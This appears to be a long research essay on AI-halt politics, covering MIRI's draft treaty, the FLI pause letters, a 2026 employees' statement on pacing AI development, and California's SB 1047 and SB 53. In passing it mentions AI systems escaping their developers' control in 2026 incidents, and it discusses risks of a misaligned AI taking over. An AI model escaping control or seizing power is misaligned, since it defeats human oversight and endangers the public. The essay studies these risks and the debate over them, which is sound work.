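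A limit on training is worth little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to do a run of 10^22 FLOP, about two years to do one of 10^24, and nearly eight years to train DeepSeek-R1 again. Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters and bring them under inspection.

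The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on some research. As developers find more efficient methods, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and nobody would need permission to train it. A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. States could not allow anyone to publish or teach research that the technical body prohibits. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

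Officials would monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff. People who report violations would get protection and, if necessary, asylum.

The draft starts with sanctions and visa bans against a country that breaks the rules. As a last resort, it allows members to sabotage AI projects by hacking, seize chips, or destroy them by military force, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters in the process. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, members could still attack it.

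Like the pivotal act, the treaty would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, by force if necessary, but governments would negotiate and enforce it. Scher and colleagues cite agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for its articles. They also address Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the nuclear treaty. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections anyway, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

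A critic who objects to rule by experts would still have reasons to object. The council could amend the agreement by consensus of its members, who at first would be only the United States and China. Other countries could make recommendations, but the council would not have to adopt them. This objection, however, is about whose politics would govern AI.

### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues say that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that it would hurt the industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak secrets. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without them. Their numbers are guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them. They also admit that the agreement might fail, for instance if a member runs a covert project or someone invents a form of AI that needs few chips.

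They also take the risk of authoritarian abuse seriously, since a state that tracks researchers and controls large computers could misuse those powers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from ruling permanently. This argument assumes that alignment is not enough, because the AI in this scenario does exactly what its owners want.

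The authors say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose to build it in stages, beginning with transparency between governments. They reject a halt by the United States alone, which they think might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also reject a short pause during which AI systems would do the alignment research, calling it "an irresponsible gamble".

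Most of these judgements are about politics, such as what China would accept, which powers a state would abuse, and how long a coalition would hold. Some of them may well be wrong. For example, the draft gives little reason why a government that thought it was winning the race would agree to stop, beyond the hope that its leaders will come to understand the danger. But the argument is political even where it is weak, and critics who think the plan is naive are disputing its politics.

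### MIRI in 2026

MIRI has spent 2026 mostly on persuasion and on the details of a halt. *MIRI Newsletter 125* reported that Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on the risks of superintelligence, and that the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated its case for an international agreement. Its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), introduced a channel for AI news, listed six new papers by the governance team for a workshop at a large machine learning conference, and offered a summary of the treaty for general readers.

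MIRI has also been working on smaller measures. In November 2025 it called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, "an exciting step". Around the same time, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke about verifying AI agreements to the scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General.

By the autumn of 2026, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning, AI systems had escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and AI executives and over a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. MIRI responded that "the global conversation on AI has begun". In a memo last updated in October 2026, MIRI also collects Chinese government statements on AI governance and argues that China has been willing to engage since at least 2017. This matters to MIRI's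 case because many people dismiss a halt on the grounds that China would never join.

### Is the halt only a way to buy time for alignment?

MIRI's turn to policy is hard to reconcile with the inevitability version of the charge, since MIRI has asked whether to build superintelligence and answered no, at least for now. The time-buying version is a more serious challenge. Großmann's main evidence for it is one sentence on MIRI's website calling for AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. He concludes that even the most prominent critics of AI development treat alignment as the central solution. He says they imagine that researchers can solve it once and for all and that development can then safely resume.

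He thinks this is a mistake for three connected reasons. People's values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there is no fixed target to align a system with. Even with a fixed target, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation, though he grants that the mathematical results behind this claim concern the worst case and that researchers can solve narrow alignment problems. And systems that are each well aligned can still do harm together. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical principles less well. AI could also overwhelm public offices by making it easy to file thousands of applications, even if every one was permissible. He therefore sees safety as continuing work for institutions, and he worries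 that people who wait for alignment will put off measures that society already needs.

The sentence does support his reading, because "until" normally implies that people may go ahead afterwards. Bourgon's announcement also supports his reading. It said that alignment research would probably not bear fruit in time unless policy could "buy the research field more time", which is the time-buying version almost word for word. Scher and colleagues write that fears of misalignment and AI takeover are their main motive. MIRI also doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence.

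But the proposed halt would not necessarily end once researchers solved alignment. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood these systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. Scher and colleagues give the agreement no expiry date. They suggest that governments lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree that their methods work, and after there are strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The monitored project answers part of Großmann's complaint, because supervision would continue after the technical breakthrough. Scher and colleagues also write that even if someone solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment.

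These passages count against the word "only" in the time-buying version, but they don't show that the other purposes carry equal weight. Scher and colleagues say that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment or concentrated power, which makes that requirement optional. They cite the Statement on Superintelligence, but their suggested conditions for lifting the halt leave out its demand for public support. A critic could fairly say that MIRI has thought much harder about how to stop AI development than about who should decide to restart it.

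MIRI doesn't treat alignment as sufficient, though. If it treats anything as sufficient to prevent a catastrophe in the coming years, it is policy. *The Problem*, MIRI's short explanation of its views, lists among its main points that "catastrophe can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response". In August 2025, MIRI's home page said that survival depends on an enforced moratorium "for as long as necessary". If Großmann is right that nobody can solve alignment, the halt would never end. His worry about delay applies to people who would let AI development continue while they wait for a technical answer, but not to MIRI. Its proposals for the present are far stricter than his, which are mostly about monitoring AI's effects and making institutions more resilient.

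The critics have better evidence in how Yudkowsky and Soares hoped people would use the halt. Soares had proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on making humans smarter, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them on computers. According to the 2024 announcement, both thought humanity should not attempt alignment until smarter people could do it. Bourgon added that others at MIRI had differing levels of hope for this.

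One reason for the proposal was political, in that regulators might find it hard to tell when alignment research had made it safe to go ahead with AI. MIRI thought human enhancement would be far less risky and its success much easier to recognise. MIRI was therefore responding to the possibility of bad institutional judgement by seeking a technology that makes the judgement easier, which is much closer to solutionism than the treaty is. Human enhancement also raises a new political question about who gets to be enhanced.

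One reader of the announcement pointed out that emulating a human mind on a computer seems to be many decades away, while dangerous AI may be only a few years away. Another argued that even the kindest person, if emulated at enormous speed and given enormous power, might destroy everyone else by accident. This reader wanted a pause to last until there was a global consensus to proceed and democratic acceptance of the remaining risk.

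Enhancement is a technological route to a technological solution, and the two men who favoured it lead MIRI's thinking. But it would work only if nobody built a superintelligence in the meantime. Enhancement could take decades, and governments would have to keep and enforce their agreement throughout.

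## Public calls to pause or slow AI development

MIRI's leaders considered a worldwide stop to AI development before dismissing it, but many other people in AI safety hardly discussed even a slowdown before 2023. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, is the best account of their reluctance. Over the next four years, scientists, celebrities and eventually the AI companies' own employees signed public statements about the danger, and several of these statements asked for ways to slow or stop AI.

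### Why so few people considered slowing down

Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI usually dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down with "of course not", then avoided the subject. They did accept that they shouldn't speed AI up, and some worked on related ideas under other names, such as moving effort toward safer kinds of AI or getting companies to slow down together later.

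Grace collected reasons that people in the alignment community gave for not trying to slow AI, many of them by raising the subject herself. The blogger Scott Alexander had already listed several: a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, leaving reckless ones in the lead; coordinating the whole world looked wildly difficult; and campaigning against AI progress would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill might matter later. Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because everyone likes jobs and cures for diseases, and he thought the attempt would make AI researchers see alignment people as enemies and Luddites. Others told Grace that a delay would only mean dying a few years later, or that safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, so the field should get close to that point quickly and then stop.

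Grace suspected that some people also had less respectable motives. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, and others found building a mind too interesting to give up.

She mainly objects to a double standard. "In technical alignment, mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts", she writes, but the same people treated the difficulty of political coordination as a reason not to try. She also thinks they underestimated how often societies hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, geoengineering, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US drug regulator banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

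This is good evidence from inside the community for the inevitability version of the charge in 2022. Grace warns, though, that she has only "a one-person window" into a large field, and that people in Washington may have talked differently. The reasons she collected are also mostly forecasts about politics, so the people who gave them had some view of why AI would be hard to stop. But if the subject was nearly taboo, as she suspects, few of them can have tested that view by debating it.

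Attitudes then changed quickly. One reader who had been hesitant about a draft of the essay later recalled that, around the time it came out, they and many others began to treat slowing AI down as a goal.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to all AI labs. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

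During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers build up AI governance, for which FLI listed seven minimum requirements. Someone who thought engineering was enough would have had no reason to ask for most of them. One was public funding for technical safety research. The others were new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, ways to tell real content from synthetic, an auditing system, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

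The letter was vaguer about how the pause would end. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, but didn't specify who "we" are, beyond insisting that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide alone. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months. It hoped a pause would give the racing companies time to coordinate and help channel political will.

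The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Within days FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. FLI's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on keeping AI under human control) and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Nobody seems to have counted the alignment researchers who signed, but they must have been a small share of the total.

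A signature on the letter is a poor guide to what the signatory believed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 of the earliest signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". Signatories wanted to give cautious companies cover, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage. This was an unreviewed course paper with a small, self-selected sample, but it suggests that the list of signatories is weak evidence of what alignment researchers think.

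### The objections from AI ethics

Researchers who study the harms AI already does were among the letter's fiercest critics. As Bristow and colleagues recount, they argued that it paid too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already causing. Many considered its view of AI's abilities hype. They have also complained more generally that talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders from present harms, and even helps the companies responsible recruit staff. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who publicly rejected the letter.

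FLI replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported measures against them, including the European Union's AI Act. On hype, it said it worked on the assumption that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but admitted that it might be wrong.

These critics objected to FLI's choice of which harms to emphasise, and to the power that choice might give the companies. Even if they are right about both, the letter is still a request for political action. But the letter does support one of their suspicions, because FLI asked for outside experts to audit the safety rules and gave the people AI already harms no part in writing them.

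### A statement without a remedy, and a protest movement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask for a pause, law or research programme. It was meant to help people voice a concern that many found difficult to raise, and to show them how many others shared it.

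The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were able to sign the statement because it left out the remedy. The first fifty names on the Center's list also include Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Only a handful of the fifty, such as Russell and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, were known mainly for work on AI safety. Someone who believes that alignment is purely an engineering problem could sign the statement, and so could someone who wants a permanent ban, so it provides almost no evidence for or against any version of the charge.

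Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies' offices and lobby politicians for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Alignment research could meet the safety condition, but not the democratic one. Most of these volunteers belong to the AI safety community only in the broad sense, so their views are weak evidence of what alignment researchers think.

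### A ban that waits for the public

On 22 October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. Vanessa Kosoy signed it, and Wei Dai cited it against MIRI's early plan. The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". They don't propose a specific law or treaty.

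Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories, a group with little in common politically. FLI's website now shows 134,015 signatories. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, has estimated that fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on reducing AI's risks. If he is right, they would make up less than 8% of the signatories even if all of them had signed.

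In 2023 FLI wanted safety rules, outside audits and well-justified confidence, all of which experts could plausibly have supplied. The 2025 statement makes public support a separate condition. If researchers proved they could align a superintelligence, the proof might persuade other scientists and satisfy the safety condition, but the public could still refuse because people didn't want to lose their jobs or be ruled by whoever owned the system. A ban on these terms does not fit the charge that the community wants a pause only to buy time for technical research.

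Nobody has defined "strong public buy-in", which weakens the demand for it. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a good result in an opinion poll. SiliconANGLE (2025) connected it to an FLI survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% of whom wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until someone proves it safe. Those who chose suspension might well consent once scientists agreed that the technology was safe, so for them the conditions of scientific agreement and public support would be nearly the same.

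### The employees' statement

The newest of the four texts is "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 people published on 28 July 2026. All of them worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did so because the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster.

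The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". Because the text does not call for a stop, it sets no condition for resuming. The signatories also did not specify what would make a slowdown necessary or who would order it.

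akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Among them are many of the best-known alignment researchers, including Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger and Chris Olah of Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Victoria Krakovna of Google. Jacob Coxon signed too, before he resigned from Anthropic. The share of alignment researchers is impossible to work out, since 267 people signed anonymously and most of the others gave only an employer or a title like "Member of Technical Staff". But the list also includes recruiters, sales staff and the head of Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains the base models behind Claude.

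Seventy signatories added comments, and a few argued for buying time for technical work. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on human oversight of AI, wrote that "the option to buy time" would allow more progress on technical safety and alignment research. Far more of the comments were about competition between companies and countries, or how quickly society can adapt. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes to set the pace of AI progress, and one Anthropic employee asked for binding regulation because of risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed partly because he feared that a badly designed slowdown would put AI in a few hands. People who comment may not be typical, but they raised these concerns without a critic prompting them.

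The statement is a weaker answer to the inevitability version of the criticism. An operations manager at Anthropic called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do", yet Anthropic is building them. She and her co-signatories would presumably reply that no company can usefully stop alone, a point that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports they make explicitly. However, OpenAI did pause some of its own training that summer.

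Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's wording, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and repeated the call in a September essay. Their support means that the two firms have publicly accepted that safety may depend on governments controlling the speed of development, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the charge that the alignment community treats AI risk as purely technical. A sceptic could still see this position as convenient for the companies, since they can ask governments to slow development and carry on until that happens.

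### The dispute over pausing

Alignment researchers who oppose or doubt a pause often worry that it could backfire. They do not usually argue that technical work makes it unnecessary. Shah, who later signed the 2026 statement, objected to Grace's essay on the grounds that slowing down could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the delay, so developers could make a sudden leap once they resumed, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between. Researchers call this unused progress an "overhang". Another reader of Grace's essay argued that safety mostly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out, and that changing the speed of development mattered less.

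Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and has written many essays on alignment, supports restraint but takes the case against it seriously. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he wrote that his biggest concern was power, because an international system strong enough to hold everyone back would tend to centralise AI development and might also give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also warned that a clumsy attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He sees a practical difficulty too, because a regime meant to give alignment researchers more time has to let them keep experimenting with AI while preventing others from using the same systems to advance it.

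The alignment researcher is more hopeful about regulation within a country. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed with AI that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards.

The most common objection is still that rivals will race ahead whatever anyone does. Economists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing regardless of the other's choice, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Grace shows with a simple game that AI may be different. Suppose that building AI costs one unit, and that a side which builds alone takes ten units from the other. Suppose also that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides ten units and leaves the winner nothing to take. The average results are then:

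- If your rival builds, you lose six units by building and ten by holding back.
- If your rival holds back, you lose one unit by building and nothing by holding back.

Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. With a much smaller chance of catastrophe, the game turns back into an arms race, and with a much larger one, nobody should build at all. Grace admits she made the numbers up, but argues that people had assumed they were in an arms race without checking.

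Carlsmith reaches a similar result with different figures. He imagines a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. But a country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, so expecting a race can cause one. (Pi made much the same argument against the safety field.) Carlsmith acknowledges that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will race anyway.

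Many experts seem willing to accept a pause that depends on evidence. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and it is easy to agree that a lab should stop under some future condition. Such a pause would also depend heavily on the judgment of the people who design the tests and decide what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

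Some of the strongest advocates of restraint want the alignment community to give up almost all technical safety work and campaign for a slowdown. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks serious technical work is worthwhile even if alignment is very hard, and he particularly wants researchers to learn how to make AI systems that can do alignment research safely. A slowdown might last only months, and he thinks it matters a great deal how much of that research AI could do in that time.

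## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

A few people in AI safety helped California state senator Scott Wiener write SB 1047, a bill that would have made the largest AI developers legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The laws that followed mostly require less of the companies.

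Lobbying for a law is political work, but the law itself can require companies to do more engineering. How strongly the bill counts as evidence against the critics therefore depends on what it would have made companies do.

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have applied to a new version of such a model if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The main compute threshold was a hundred times the one at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs, so the bill would have affected only a few very large developers.

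Those developers had to guard against "critical harms". These included using a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, or to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered a case close to what alignment researchers fear, in which a model acting with little human oversight did that much harm in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

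Several of the duties required technical methods. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its safeguards, its tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and make harmful actions traceable to the model.

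The bill left the choice of methods to the companies, and the available methods were weak. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Semafor, 2024) noted that people often discover unusual failures only after a model is public.

Other duties were purely legal. A developer had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent a catastrophe. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

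The whistleblower protections were broad. An employee could tell the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. They also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

Independent audits would have combined both kinds of duty. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have read documents and found out who was in charge, but would also have had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care in testing its models, which takes technical skill.

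The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke its rules. If the violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of its competitors. This would have given companies a reason to keep up with the best safety practice in the industry, although the state never specified what that practice was.

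The bill's drafters treated engineering as necessary, but they evidently did not expect developers to test their models properly, or to be honest about the results, without a legal reason to do so. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the alignment community treats AI risk as purely technical. A critic could still say that the bill's main purpose was to make companies apply a technical solution. That describes many of its duties, but not its protection for whistleblowers.

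### Who wrote and backed it

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) reported that the fund helped to draft the bill. The fund's senior policy counsel said the Center had set it up partly because Wiener got in touch.

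Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, gives the supporters' account of how the alliance came about, mostly from anonymous sources. In this account, Economic Security came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academics and others train AI models without raising large sums from investors. Economic Security was not part of the AI safety community, and the bill apparently combined its wishes with those of the safety groups. Critics complain that alignment people neglect who builds AI and who gains from it. SB 1047 addressed that question, but the part that did so most directly came from outside the field. An early version of the bill also required developers to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully in deciding who could use their models, but the legislature had removed these requirements by August.

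Some technical researchers also supported the bill. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) counted more than 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of frontier AI companies among the backers, along with unions, actors and the National Organization for Women. It offered journalists interviews with Jeffrey Wu and William Saunders, who had led teams working on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. These endorsements show that some people in the narrow community, as well as the broad one, supported binding rules, though they don't show what most alignment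 researchers thought.

Supporters wanted a statute partly because they doubted that an executive order would survive a change of president. In 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring developers of powerful models to share test results with the government. Wiener told Semafor that any president can change an executive order, and the Center for AI Safety and related groups worried that Donald Trump would undo this one. Trump did revoke it on his first day back in office.

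Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would kill everyone. He was trying to win votes, so the remark is weak evidence of his own reasons, but it describes the bill accurately. A rule against helping terrorists make a biological weapon is useful whether or not alignment turns out to be hard, and the bill had no provision ending it once researchers solved alignment. The charge that regulation is meant to buy time for alignment research therefore fits SB 1047 poorly.

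### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The best-known complaint about the bill's backers concerned money. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for making AI systems more secure. In June 2024, a day after the company's public launch, Gorrell reported that its products seemed suited to supplying the audit data the bill would require. If so, Hendrycks stood to profit from a bill his own organisation had helped write.

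Gray Swan (2024) replied five weeks later that it took no position on the bill, was not and would not become an auditing company, and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reports that he announced this on X. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million.

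Pi repeated the complaint in April 2025 as an example of how the safety field neglects power. Pi describes Hendrycks as drafting the bill while running a for-profit evaluation company, but leaves out that Hendrycks had given up his stake nine months earlier. The complaint was reasonable when Gorrell made it, and people who help write a law should disclose such interests before a journalist finds them. By giving up his stake, Hendrycks answered the part of the complaint about personal profit.

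Pi's wider objection still applies after the divestment. Pi argues that the same funders support both the organisations that test AI models and the policy groups that recommend testing as the main way to govern AI. People who are good at evaluating models may sincerely come to believe that the law should require evaluation, and SB 1047 did rely heavily on tests and audits. This version of the critics' charge is more interesting than the strong one because it can be true even of people who work full-time on legislation, since they may favour the political measures that make most use of technical skills.

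Pi's complaint about rule by experts is less convincing here. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness, and because federal agencies have weapons expertise that a state lacks. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In his view, states could still make rules about deepfakes or bias in hiring.

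According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board only to argue that California was the wrong government to enforce such measures. He did not claim that OpenAI's own safety research made a law unnecessary.

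Anthropic (2024) asked for amendments to SB 1047 in July and got many of them. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Astral Codex Ten counts the company as a supporter, which overstates the support in the letter.

Amodei argued that safety methods were changing too fast for the state to prescribe them. He thought the state should instead require each company to have a safety plan and be honest about it, and hold the company liable if a weak plan led to a catastrophe. He thought liability would also push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models. Several companies had already adopted such plans voluntarily, but nothing stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. Amodei expected AI to make serious misuse possible within one to three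 years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

On that last point, Anthropic valued the law as a way to get technical work done, which is close to what the critics suspect. Its other points were about incentives and honesty. The company also had its own interests. It wanted less enforcement before any harm occurred, and it complained that the whistleblower protections were "overly expansive" and open to abuse. The legislature kept those protections.

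The split between the companies is also relevant to an older suspicion that talk of catastrophe serves the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a bill that the Center for AI Safety had sponsored. But Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, so industry interests were on both sides.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Small, specialised models might be as dangerous as big, expensive ones, he argued, so a law aimed only at the big ones could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data.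 He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Part of this objection resembles the academic critics' framing trap, the mistake of judging a technology apart from where people use it. A model that is harmless in an office may do damage in a hospital, and regulators can't tell that from the size of its training run. The objection is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. If terrorists adapt a company's model to build a weapon, the company is the last party the law can reach, because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a regulator can't rely on terrorists to obey the rules for high-risk uses.

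The blog also expresses doubt that Newsom meant what he wrote about small models, since opponents had mostly demanded guarantees that the law would not apply to them. It attributes the veto to pressure from wealthy technology investors. That explanation is plausible, but it relies on the word of people who had just lost the fight over the bill.

### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies report serious incidents and disclose how they manage risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener put some of these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

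The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". The main differences are these:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
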